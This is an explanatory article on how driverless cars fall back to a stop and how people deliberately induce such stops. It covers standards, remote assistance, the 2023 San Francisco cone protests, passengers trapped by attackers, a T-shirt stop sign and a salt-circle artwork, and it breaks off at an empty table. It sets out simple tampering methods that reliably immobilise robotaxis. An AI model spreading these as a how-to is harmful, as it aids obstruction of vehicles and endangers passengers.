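# Physical tampering that makes driverless cars stop: how their safety fallback can be triggered on purpose

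## How a driverless car stops when it cannot carry on

The hardware and software that drive a driverless car make up its automated driving system (ADS). Several companies run driverless vehicles on public roads as taxis, shuttles and freight trucks. Waymo alone had about 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Because nobody on board can take over, the ADS must be able to stop the vehicle by itself whenever it cannot continue safely. People outside the car can also deliberately cause it to stop (an induced stop), as protesters in San Francisco did with traffic cones in 2023. Where the car stops, how long it stays there and who can get it moving again depend on which stopping function they trigger.

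Most driverless cars observe the road with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras capture colour and shape, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser light. Perception software uses the sensor signals to work out the type and position of each object around the car. Planning software then selects a path and a speed. The part of it that decides whether to go, stop, turn or change lane is called behavioural planning. Control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A stop can begin at any of these stages. For example, a sensor may break, perception software may detect an object that is not there, or planning software may find no path it rates as safe.

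SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, defines levels of driving automation in J3016. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the ADS must handle its own failures without help from anyone on board. It drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. For example, a robotaxi's domain might cover one city's streets in any weather except heavy snow. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

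### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is what the system does when it can no longer carry on with the trip. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard numbered 23793-1, three kinds of event lead to fallback: a fault in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, a risk that the car will leave its operational design domain, and, at Level 3, a person who does not take over when requested. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in lane or pulling over. The manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, which ISO defines, following its joint vocabulary with SAE, as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

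The requirement that the car be stopped is fairly new in definitions of the minimal risk condition. SAE's 2018 definition did not contain the word "stopped". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary of automated driving, includes its earlier versions. The January 2020 version required only a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, which a car moving slowly along a quiet road could have met. By June 2020 the wording required a standstill. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), part of an EU-funded taxonomy, records the standstill as the "current consensus".

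Degraded driving, in which a damaged car continues at lower speed or only on certain roads, falls outside the current definitions, but engineers still plan for it. A car with a spare for the failed part may be able to finish its trip without falling back to a standstill.

J3016 also has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path when the ADS can no longer perform a fallback. This function belongs to the vehicle, not the ADS. A bystander would see no difference between this stop and a fallback by the ADS, since both leave a driverless car standing in the road.

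### Where the car stops

The forms of fallback differ in how much working equipment they need. In the simplest, which ISO calls a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. For an in-lane stop, the car must also detect its lane and steer within it. To pull over, the ADS must also detect whether the way to the shoulder or kerb is clear. If more of its equipment still works, the car can drive on to a safer place, for instance by leaving the motorway or finding a parking space.

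*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (June 2019), a seven-page document from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, is an early attempt to match these forms to circumstances. The Consortium sorted the outcomes into two groups, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path", and preferred the first wherever the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects. Most of the document covers the exceptions. A car on reserve power in stop-and-go traffic may run out of electricity before it reaches the side of the road. A broken axle prevents the car from pulling over, and collision damage may too. If readings from several redundant sensors conflict on a large scale, the ADS should make a controlled stop where it is. It should do the same in a sudden white-out, on a flooded road, or at a fallen tree where the shoulder is blocked too; there the car should wait until the obstruction clears or the fleet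 operator deals with it.

Under another rule in the list, the car should stop in its path if its security monitor detects a cyberattack for which it has no known countermeasure. The Consortium classes this as failure mitigation, not as a minimal risk condition, because it regards the ADS as incapacitated from that moment. It recommends stopping because a controlled stop is better than letting the car roll on until it runs out of momentum or hits something. It also wants designers to ensure that a car can stop this way anywhere in its operational design domain.

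That reasoning holds for a car that an intruder might otherwise steer. It also means that an attacker who fails to gain control may still stop the car in a traffic lane, because detecting the attack is enough to make it stop. This trade-off exists even though the Consortium marked the document as interim work and no manufacturer has to follow it.

It is disputed whether a car that has stopped in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. J3016 lets the condition vary with the failure and the surroundings, so a lane stop can qualify. To resolve the ambiguity, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best state that the ADS can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* condition is the state that a sound ADS should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. The two are the same when a driveshaft snaps in heavy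 traffic or a blizzard closes a narrow road, since no driver could get the car to the shoulder. They differ when a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors. The car can perhaps do no better than stop in its lane, but a vehicle with working sensors could have reached the shoulder, and the Center counts this difference as a failure of the ADS.

The argument for the stricter measure is that the definition of Level 4 is circular without it. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can manage, every system that reliably stops somewhere achieves it, and nothing separates Level 4 from Level 3. The post concedes that, in practice, it is hard to say where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator could belong to either. Deliberate interference with sensors resembles the deer strike. A car that stops in its lane because someone has blinded its sensors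 may satisfy J3016, but it falls short of the expected condition if the shoulder was free.

### What the standards and rules require

ISO 23793-1 covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and sets minimum requirements and tests for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. ISO registered a project for a second part, on the shoulder stop, in August 2024. ISO requires the car to stop in the safest way it can, which may not be the quickest, so the manoeuvre is not emergency braking. The car may break traffic rules while doing so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, the ADS cannot resume normal operation automatically.

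The ISO standard does not cover how a system detects failures or when it should start the stopping manoeuvre. ISO says this is because there are many cases and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. This leaves a large gap for induced stops, because a manufacturer can meet every requirement for how its car comes to rest even if the car starts the manoeuvre on false evidence.

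The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation will be blocked if more than a fifth of them do. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which the regulation would apply.

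The UN text specifies when a car must reach a "mitigated" risk condition, but not how, or where the car should end up. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Its examples of acceptable stopping places include the car's lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking space. SAE had wanted more precision. Its April comment, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), held that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available as fallback. A companion comment, SAE's *ADS* (2026), pointed out that the draft regulation did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a car that reached its risk condition in one. On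 that reading, a car that shuts down in the middle of a junction complies with the rule, and the regulator may never learn of it.

China's mandatory standard is stricter about where the car stops. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, a Level 3 car must try to stop at the roadside and may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car stops in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

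### What remote staff can do

Many of the stops that people see on the street happen because the car has sent a query to a human, not because of a fault. In remote assistance, staff at a distance give the ADS information or suggest a path, usually without steering the car. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a network. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) adopts SAE's definitions to distinguish the two roles.

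Seven companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. The trucking company Aurora wrote that its specialists can only inform or advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave much the same account. Waymo's staff answer requests from its cars but do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, and Waymo wrote that its automated driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

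Two companies, Waymo and Tesla, have some means of moving a car remotely. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

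Elsewhere the ADS makes the final decision, which limits what staff can do about an induced stop. According to Motional's letter, the car will not proceed if it detects an object in its planned path, whatever the agent suggests. The agent can still propose a way round the object.

If Motional's vehicles lose their connection during a remote support session, they perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, while Waymo's can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. The companies present all this as proof that the vehicles do not depend on people. However, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) concluded from its investigation that reliance on remote workers raises questions about how autonomous the cars are.

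### Yielding, waiting and falling back

News reports tend to describe any motionless robotaxi as stalled. At least three different things may have happened, and they end in different ways.

In a **yielding stop**, the car is working normally and waits for its path to clear. When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, for example, the perception software detects a person in the path and the planner holds the car until the person reaches the far kerb. The car then drives off by itself, so someone who causes a yielding stop with their own body has to stay where they are to keep it going. ISO counts such temporary stops as part of ordinary driving as long as the car remains within its operational design domain.

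A **waiting stop** begins when the planner finds no acceptable way forward or the software needs confirmation from a person. Motional gives the example of a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The car stops safely and sends its remote centre a description of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two successive lane changes to reach an outer lane. The ADS then checks the surroundings again and moves if the manoeuvre is safe. A remote answer ends the stop, unless the planner finds a way forward first.

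These two kinds of stop can overlap within a minute. Waymo described a car that had been waiting for an answer from its remote staff. After they suggested a path, the car held back to yield to a bicyclist who was about to ride into that path, then went ahead when the road cleared.

The **true fallback** starts when something fails or when conditions fall outside the operational design domain. BSI's example is a low-speed town shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. The shuttle cannot reliably measure what lies ahead, so it stops at once without looking for a place to park. Advice from a remote agent does not replace the missing measurements, and the ADS cannot resume by itself. The shuttle stays where it is until a technician repairs the sensor or someone drives or tows it away.

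A waiting stop can turn into a minimal risk condition even when the car has no fault. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a situation remotely, the company treats the car as being in this condition and may send field workers to it. An outsider who creates a problem that remote staff cannot solve can therefore stop the car for as long as a broken sensor would.

Official counts do not separate cars that need help from cars that are only waiting very well. California's Public Utilities Commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when many traffic lights went dark and remote staff fell behind in responding, Waymo (2026) logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area in eleven hours. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and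 workers retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo added that the total may include cars merely queuing behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each event could establish whether the car had needed help.

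## The 2023 San Francisco traffic-cone protests

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Placing a cone took seconds and required no technical knowledge, and the protesters could leave at once, unlike someone who stops a car with their body.

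### The group and its "Week of Cone"

Safe Street Rebel formed during the pandemic to keep two San Francisco roads free of cars, and later campaigned more broadly for walking and public transport. In Vice's *‘Week of Cone’*, a member called driverless cars another way for the industry to entrench dependence on cars. The member objected that state agencies, not the city, decided whether the vehicles could operate there, and that residents had become unpaid test subjects. The member also said the cars had grown more aggressive and had begun edging forward when someone was on a crossing, instead of stopping short of it.

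The group discovered its method by chance. One night some members saw a motionless robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet. They did not know whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a breakdown. They tried putting a cone on another vehicle, and it worked.

On 5 July the group announced a "Week of Cone", timed to end with a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on the two companies' permits. In its video, the group accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles and invited viewers to join in, as long as the car was empty (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). A copy on Twitter drew more than three million views in two days. The local news site SFist (2023) was sceptical at first, because the video's clips lasted two or three seconds and did not show that the cone caused the stop.

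On 8 July, a reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles as they stopped two Cruise cars and a Waymo in just over an hour. They said they avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of a junction because they wanted to be "provocative" and not disruptive. Their rule was to stop only empty cars, but they failed to see a passenger through the dark windows of one Waymo. The passenger swore at them, and they then agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure that nobody was inside.

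In late August, members also let a car carrying a passenger drive on undisturbed, then put a cone on an empty Waymo. Its side lights began to flash, and it stayed in the middle of the street. Kerr (2023) saw this happen and reported it in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, a broadcast for the US radio network NPR.

### How many cars, and for how long

There is no complete count of the conings, as the group called them. Members told Mission Local they had stopped about ten vehicles on their best night, sometimes catching the same Cruise car more than once. KPIX's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported dozens of conings in two weeks. A month later, NPR's written account, in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, reported dozens over several months. These figures come from the group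 or from journalists who covered it, and neither company gave a number.

At a hearing on 7 August, the companies did give the CPUC general figures for stranded cars. According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise's field staff had to retrieve or restart cars 177 times between 1 January and 18 July. Cruise attributed about 22 per cent of these cases (roughly 39) to "unwanted public interactions", a category that also covered slashed tyres and broken windows. If Cruise counted conings in this category, at most about 39 of them required a staff visit in that period, and probably fewer.

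Waymo's figure of 58 can't be used to count conings because it covered only trips with a passenger on board, which the protesters tried to avoid disrupting, and only the period up to 30 June, before the Week of Cone began.

The sources roughly agree on response times. The group told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten minutes. Waymo told the CPUC that the average was about ten minutes for its 58 cases, with some resolved in two. Cruise gave 14 minutes, but the transcript does not make clear whether this was an average or an upper limit.

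These numbers lend some support to Cruise's statement to Vice that the conings had no significant impact on its service. The companies reported having about 300 Cruise cars and 100 Waymos on the streets at night. Ten stops of ten minutes each would have taken less than two hours of driving from the two fleets combined. Anyone stuck behind a stopped car was still delayed, and a coning that took a stranger a few seconds required a visit from a paid field team.

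### What the companies and the city replied

Waymo called placing cones on its cars vandalism and promised to report interference with them to the police. Under California law, vandalism involves defacing, damaging or destroying property. Vice asked how a cone could qualify and had received no answer when it published. Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and its deliveries of meals to people short of food, and warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. SFist reported that neither company would confirm or deny that the trick worked. Waymo said the group's "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect but didn't explain which part.

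The city's transport agency had complained for months that disabled driverless cars held up buses and emergency crews, but it did not take the protesters' side. It said in a tweet quoted by Mission Local that it did not endorse any action that might increase the number of disabled cars on the streets. The agency had recorded nearly 600 incidents of all kinds since June 2022, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023), and the fire chief told the August hearing of 55 written reports of interference with her crews that year.

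SFist pointed out the contradiction in protesting against cars blocking the street by making them block it. The group replied that the cars did this anyway. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser told NPR.

The city's evidence at the hearing partly supports this. Julia Friedlander, speaking for San Francisco, said that monthly reports of incidents had risen during 2023 and peaked in June. City staff had recently reviewed a handful of troubling cases with the companies, which had recorded none of them as a vehicle retrieval or a minimal risk condition. The official figures for stranded cars therefore left out the stops that worried the fire department.

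### The August vote

The CPUC postponed the vote planned for 13 July. ABC7 News' *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* quoted both companies objecting to the delay, which Waymo said had "critical impacts on road safety". The commission voted on 10 August, three days after the hearing, and approved both applications by three votes to one. The fifth commissioner, Karen Douglas, was absent, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2023).

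The decision let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour. Previously, Cruise could charge for them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and only in parts of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board (CPUC, 2023). Many reports presented the decision as permission to run driverless taxis round the clock, but both companies could already do so throughout the city if the rides were free. Cruise had told the hearing that the vote would not change the number of its cars, because its permit from another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), already let it expand. In a motion asking the commission to suspend the Cruise approval, San Francisco (2023) described it as an expansion with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. The city filed a similar motion against Waymo's approval.

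The group therefore failed in its immediate aim. The DMV made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet later in August, but it did so because a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine. The group did get attention. About 35 media outlets had asked it for interviews by the fourth night, and a weakness that the companies would not discuss became widely known.

### Why a cone on the bonnet worked

NPR asked both companies why a cone disabled their cars. Neither responded, and neither appears to have explained it since. NPR also consulted Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied over-cautious driving software, but his findings came from open-source systems rather than these companies' cars. Press statements about the cause are therefore conjecture, even when they sound certain. Three explanations are plausible.

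The first explanation is that the cone blocked a sensor's view. The protesters guessed this themselves, telling Vice that the cone partly obstructed the roof lidar, much as it would obstruct a human driver's view. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* stated as a fact that the cone kept the roof cameras and lidar from working properly. Hope (2023), in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco*, wrote more loosely that it confused the sensors. If this explanation is right, the car performed a true fallback, like the shuttle with a damaged lidar in BSI's example. But a cone on the bonnet hides only part of the scene from a sensor on the roof, so the explanation works only if the software treated that partial loss as serious enough to end the trip.

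Another possibility is that every sensor was working and the car detected the cone. The perception software would then have reported a solid object touching the front of the vehicle, the planner would have found no safe way forward, and the car would have made a yielding stop for an object that was never going to move. Remote staff might not have been able to help either, if Waymo or Cruise had a rule like Motional's against driving towards an object in the car's path. Mission Local offered a narrower version, in which the cars treated any cone as a sign of an emergency. In that version the cars were reacting to cones in particular, whereas the general version predicts that other objects of that size would also stop them.

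The third possibility is a company rule that a car must wait for inspection after someone has tampered with it. KPIX reported that the cones triggered the cars' "safety system" and that a technician then had to reset them. Some of Cruise's evidence to the CPUC makes such a rule believable. Its remote staff could watch a car's cameras and order it into a minimal risk condition, and Cruise blamed about 17 per cent of its retrievals on staff giving that order too readily. An employee who saw masked strangers putting something on the bonnet might well have given it. But in NPR's written account, the lights flashed as soon as the cone was in place, which suggests that the car itself reacted first.

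More than one of these explanations may be true. A blocked view or a detected object would explain why the car stopped, and an inspection rule would explain how long it stayed stopped. The car's records, or its behaviour after someone removed the cone, could show which explanations are correct.

| Explanation | What the car's records would show | What would happen without the cone |
|---|---|---|
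| Blocked sensor view | A warning that a sensor was obstructed | The view returns, but a car already in fallback may still need a reset |
| Object against the car's body | An object in the path, with all sensors healthy | The car drives off by itself |
| Rule requiring inspection | A tampering alert, or an order from remote staff | The car waits until staff release it |

The companies have not published such records, and news reports conflict on whether removing the cone was enough to get a car moving again. KPIX said the cars were stuck until a technician came, while NPR said a car stayed frozen until someone removed the cone. The *San Francisco Standard*, in a passage reproduced by WCP Blog, said either could end the stop. The two companies' cars may have behaved differently.

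In about a quarter of Cruise's 177 cases, staff only had to clear away an obstruction before the car carried on. In another 37 per cent, they had to do something to the car itself before it would go, and in 34 per cent they drove it back to base. Cruise did not say which of these groups the coned cars fell into.

Waymo came closest to a public explanation at the same hearing, when David Margines, a director of product management, said the causes of its 58 stops included "some action taken by a passenger or a pedestrian" that kept the car from driving on. He did not mention cones, and his remark is consistent with all three explanations.

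The security writer Bruce Schneier called the trick "delightfully low-tech", and readers debated it in the comments on his post, *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023). One reader, who signed as Brad Templeton, the name of a well-known writer on driverless cars, argued that vehicles built to stop whenever anything is wrong were doing their job, and that this was "not even a bug". Another, Clive Robinson, agreed that a car should not drive off with a loose object on its bonnet, but replied that a human driver can get out and remove the cone, while a driverless car can only wait, so anyone can exploit it. Both points are valid. The cars were right to stop, but their inability to start again without a person on the spot was a weakness.

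### Whether it still works

It is not publicly known whether a cone on the bonnet would stop a robotaxi today. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the question now concerns Waymo and its newer competitors. Margines told the CPUC in 2023 that Waymo's latest software would have avoided most of the 58 stops or ended them without a visit from staff. Those stops predated the Week of Cone, and he gave no separate figure for interference by the public.

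Cones placed around a driverless car can still stop it. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man repeatedly trapped Waymos this way in Denver in the autumn of 2026. Those cars were correctly avoiding cones on the road, so the incidents do not show how they would respond to a cone on the bonnet.

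## Stopping a car by standing in front of it or imitating a road signal

A person who stands in front of a robotaxi causes a yielding stop. The car has correctly detected someone in its path and should stop, so an engineer reviewing the records would find nothing to repair. The software cannot distinguish someone who is lost or drunk from someone waiting for the passenger to open the door just from seeing them stand there. With a cone on the bonnet, there may be an error to fix, such as software that ends the trip because the view is slightly obstructed.

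Having to stay in front of the car hardly deters someone whose target is the passenger, since he wants to be there anyway.

### Three riders who could not get away

In late September 2024, Amina V. was riding in the front passenger seat of a Waymo in San Francisco. AI Incident Database's *Incident 854* gives the date as 30 September, but that was the Monday she posted her video, and the ride was the weekend before. While the car waited at a red light on Mission Street, a man stood in front of it. He left and returned with a second man, and they demanded her phone number. She repeatedly asked them to move and told them they were holding up traffic.

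She told KQED that the exchange lasted a few minutes, during which the car displayed a message that help was coming shortly. After the men moved, the car stayed where it was until she pressed the in-car support button. The agents, who seemed to know about the problem already, asked if she was all right and offered to involve the police. She declined, and the car set off. They called as she neared her destination and again some hours later, and gave her at least one free ride.

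Oddly, by her account, blocking the car kept it stopped for a while even after the men had gone. The yielding stop may have turned into a waiting stop, or staff may have held the car until they had spoken to her.

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home in a driverless car in San Francisco with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming at them. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car did not drive them away during the attack, which lasted about six minutes.

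The third rider, Sherman Watson, was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo late on 9 May 2026 when it pulled up to a traffic light at Pierce and Lombard streets, in the city's Marina District. One of two men grabbed the bumper, and the car did not move. The men then climbed on it and smashed its windows. During the attack, remote support declined Watson's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, which relies on a San Francisco Chronicle article. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

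Watson said the attack lasted roughly ten minutes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He could not sound the horn. He has since asked Waymo for the car's video, but the company refused because it saw no proper legal justification for the request. The footage would show where each man stood and when, and therefore whether the car ever had a clear way out.

### Why Waymo keeps the car still

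Waymo's reported policy is not to send a car off while someone is standing close to it, evidently to protect that person. Someone leaning on a door or holding a bumper could end up under a wheel if the car pulled away, and neither the software nor an agent watching through cameras can be certain that the person is an attacker. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asked whether Fulop's car should have tried to manoeuvre away even if it might have struck the man or a pedestrian.

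Waymo told KQED that support agents are available at all hours to talk riders through such a situation and coordinate with the police. It said riders in immediate danger should call 911 themselves or press the emergency button in the app. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* adds that Waymo can send a human driver to take over a car in serious trouble. Waymo's remote operators do not deal with threats to riders, and their tool for moving a stopped car is slower than walking pace, which is too slow to have gotten Watson away from anyone.

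Riders object that the policy protects the person outside the car rather than the one inside. "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," Fulop said, and he stopped using Waymo at night. Another rider, whose car was waiting at a light when a man outside pulled a knife, wrote of feeling helpless without a driver who could have "floored the gas". In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded the car of Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer. Getting out is a poor alternative. When men began jumping on another Waymo in San Francisco, the women inside stepped out and were then locked out. Amina V. was less critical than most. She said she might ride in a Waymo again and suggested that the cars avoid certain areas.

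Waymo called situations like hers "exceedingly rare" and pointed to the roughly 100,000 rides a week it provided at the time. It did not say how many rides had been blocked, but the claim is probably true. Soon after her case, Gazetteer SF could not find any report of a violent assault or robbery of a robotaxi passenger. But rarity is a weaker defence here than it would be for a random mechanical fault, because an attacker chooses when to stop the car, perhaps after seeing a video of one standing still.

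Safe Street Rebel, by contrast, complained that the cars edged forward at crossings. SFist noted in 2026 that Waymo's software had become somewhat more assertive but was still very cautious around crossings whenever pedestrians were near. Pedestrians who want the car to keep its distance and passengers who want it to push through want the same behaviour changed in opposite ways.

### Whether a human driver would have done better

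People block human drivers too, as defenders of the cars can point out. According to the Star's report, though, a taxi driver would simply have driven away. That is plausible for Fulop, whose attacker must have spent part of the six minutes at the side of the car, where he could reach the windows. It is less convincing for Amina V., because two men were standing directly in front of her car and traffic was held up behind it. A taxi driver could not have driven away either without running them over.

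The comparison therefore holds when every way out is closed, but a human driver has more options than a robotaxi when some way out remains. Gazetteer SF points out that a human driver would try to flee, if necessary by leaving the road, and that robotaxi software includes no such behaviour. A driver can also sound the horn, reverse, or creep forward to show that the car is about to leave. In Watson's case, the road was empty when he first saw someone approaching in the dark, and a nervous driver might have gone through the red light then. Once the man was holding the bumper, driving off could have dragged him, so a careful driver might also have hesitated.

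Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Gazetteer SF that human drivers "don't just drive" but are also responsible, like a ship's captain, for whatever happens to the vehicle. A computer that can only navigate traffic doesn't take on that responsibility. He doubted that ordinary call-centre staff could do so by driving remotely, because they would need longer to understand the situation than the rider could safely wait. His objection is fair for the incident with a knife at the window, which was over in moments, but weaker for the attacks on Fulop and Watson, which went on for minutes.

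A robotaxi is also more predictable than a human driver. Someone who steps in front of one can be nearly sure that it will stay where it is, whereas they do not know what a taxi driver will do, and that uncertainty gives the taxi's passenger some protection.

But a company cannot easily give its cars the freedom a human driver has. A taxi driver who hits an attacker while escaping has made one decision, under threat, about a person in plain view. A company that programmed its cars to force their way out would be making that decision in advance for thousands of vehicles, and some of the people in front of them would be protesters, or children playing a prank. Riders do lose some protection without a driver who can force a way out, but it is unclear whether software could restore it without putting other people at risk.

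### Signals that anyone can produce

Cars also stop for things that could not damage them. Drivers respect a painted line, for example, because a road authority put it there. A car stops for an **obstacle** to avoid hitting it, and for an **instruction** because someone entitled to direct traffic has given it.

Lidar can detect a person standing four metres ahead, and the car has to stop whoever that person is. But no sensor can detect whether the city put up a sign. A stored map helps with permanent signs, since a stop sign that was not there last week is suspicious, but it does not help with temporary ones. Road crews put out new signs and cones every day, and a car that ignored everything missing from its map would drive into their work zones.

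Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, tested in 2024 whether Waymos would stop for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. According to CarScoops, he first came out from behind parked cars and showed the shirt to approaching Waymos, which stopped. Viewers objected that the cars might have been stopping for a pedestrian about to step into the road. He repeated the test from the pavement, and a car still stopped. The results were less consistent at night, possibly because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

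CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* also reports that the car drove on both when Carr walked away and when he only hid the shirt. If he was still standing in the same place when he hid it, the car had been responding to the printed sign rather than to his body. This is the best evidence of what stopped the car, but it comes only from videos that Carr chose to post, with no count of failed attempts. Waymo did not immediately comment.

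OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes the stop to the system mistaking the shirt for a real traffic signal. Carr himself thought the car might have mistaken him for a construction worker holding up a stop sign. If so, the car was following a good rule, because road workers do hold up signs in places that can't be mapped in advance, and drivers have to obey them.

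Carr's trick differs from the usual laboratory attack on sign recognition. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) put multicoloured stickers on stop and speed limit signs and showed that vehicles' recognition systems could miss real signs or detect ones that did not exist. A person looking at the same road would not make those mistakes, so engineers have a recognition error to correct. The software read the stop sign on Carr's shirt correctly, as a person would, but failed to take into account that a sign on a T-shirt has no authority over traffic.

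Hand gestures raise the same problem as printed signs. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if someone who is not a police officer directs traffic and waves the car through a red light. He argues that driving is as much a social behaviour as a matter of rules, and that people judge such situations by reading one another. A car that is too sceptical of gestures is also dangerous. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that demanded proof of identity before obeying would fail in this way more often.

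A police officer standing in a junction both blocks the road and directs traffic, so an observer can't easily tell what a car has understood. In a discussion of a Waymo video on the blog of brad (2019), one commenter suggested that the car might have stopped, waited for cross traffic and gone ahead in the same way without understanding the officer's hand signal. The car probably did need to recognise that the person was likely a police officer, since otherwise it would have yielded as it would to a pedestrian.

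### The salt circle

The best-known image of a car trapped by road markings alone is a work of art. In *Autonomous Trap 001*, the artist James Bridle performed a "salt circle trap" on Mount Parnassus in Greece on 14 March 2017 (Bridle, 2017). Two rings of salt surrounded a parked car, with a dashed line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. On a road, drivers may cross such a double line from the dashed side but not from the solid side, so a car that follows this rule could enter the circle but not leave it.

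The artist Bridle said in Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, "I don't actually have a self-driving car, unfortunately." Museums nonetheless present the piece as if it had worked. Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001* describes a car, programmed to follow the road rules, that "is trapped". *Autonomous Trap 001*, from the German art and media centre ZKM, describes a car that cannot leave without breaking its own programming.

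The vehicle in the pictures was an ordinary car that Bridle had fitted with cameras and driven around Greece to collect training data. A neural network then learned which speeds and steering angles went with which road conditions. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, Bridle said that this software could keep to a lane and react to other vehicles, but only "in a very limited way", and that the car in the video was not autonomous. The circle therefore did not trap an automated system.

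The performance showed that one person with a few kilos of salt can make a marking that people recognise as a traffic rule. Bridle's prints of the network's activity also showed that it gave most weight to the edges of the road and the white lines, so a forged line would at least be in the part of the scene the software relied on most. The work only suggested that a commercial car would be trapped. Bridle argued that any machine trained to obey the rules of the road "would and should" obey this one, but called it an open question whether such rules were in the training data of real vehicles.

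It is doubtful that the salt circle would trap a driverless car. A human driver would realise that no road authority would forbid every way out of a car park, and would drive across the line. A planner that never crossed solid lines would be stuck, but one that weighed crossing the line against staying put forever could leave by itself or stop and request help. Remote staff could then suggest a path over the salt, and no object would be in the way to keep the car from following it. A robotaxi with working remote assistance might therefore only stop and wait for help.

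### Sorting the cases

Staff can tell a car to ignore a false road signal, but they cannot have it drive through a person standing in front of it. The classification below therefore shows who can end each stop.

| Case | What stopped the car, or might stop it | What could end the stop |
|---|---|---|
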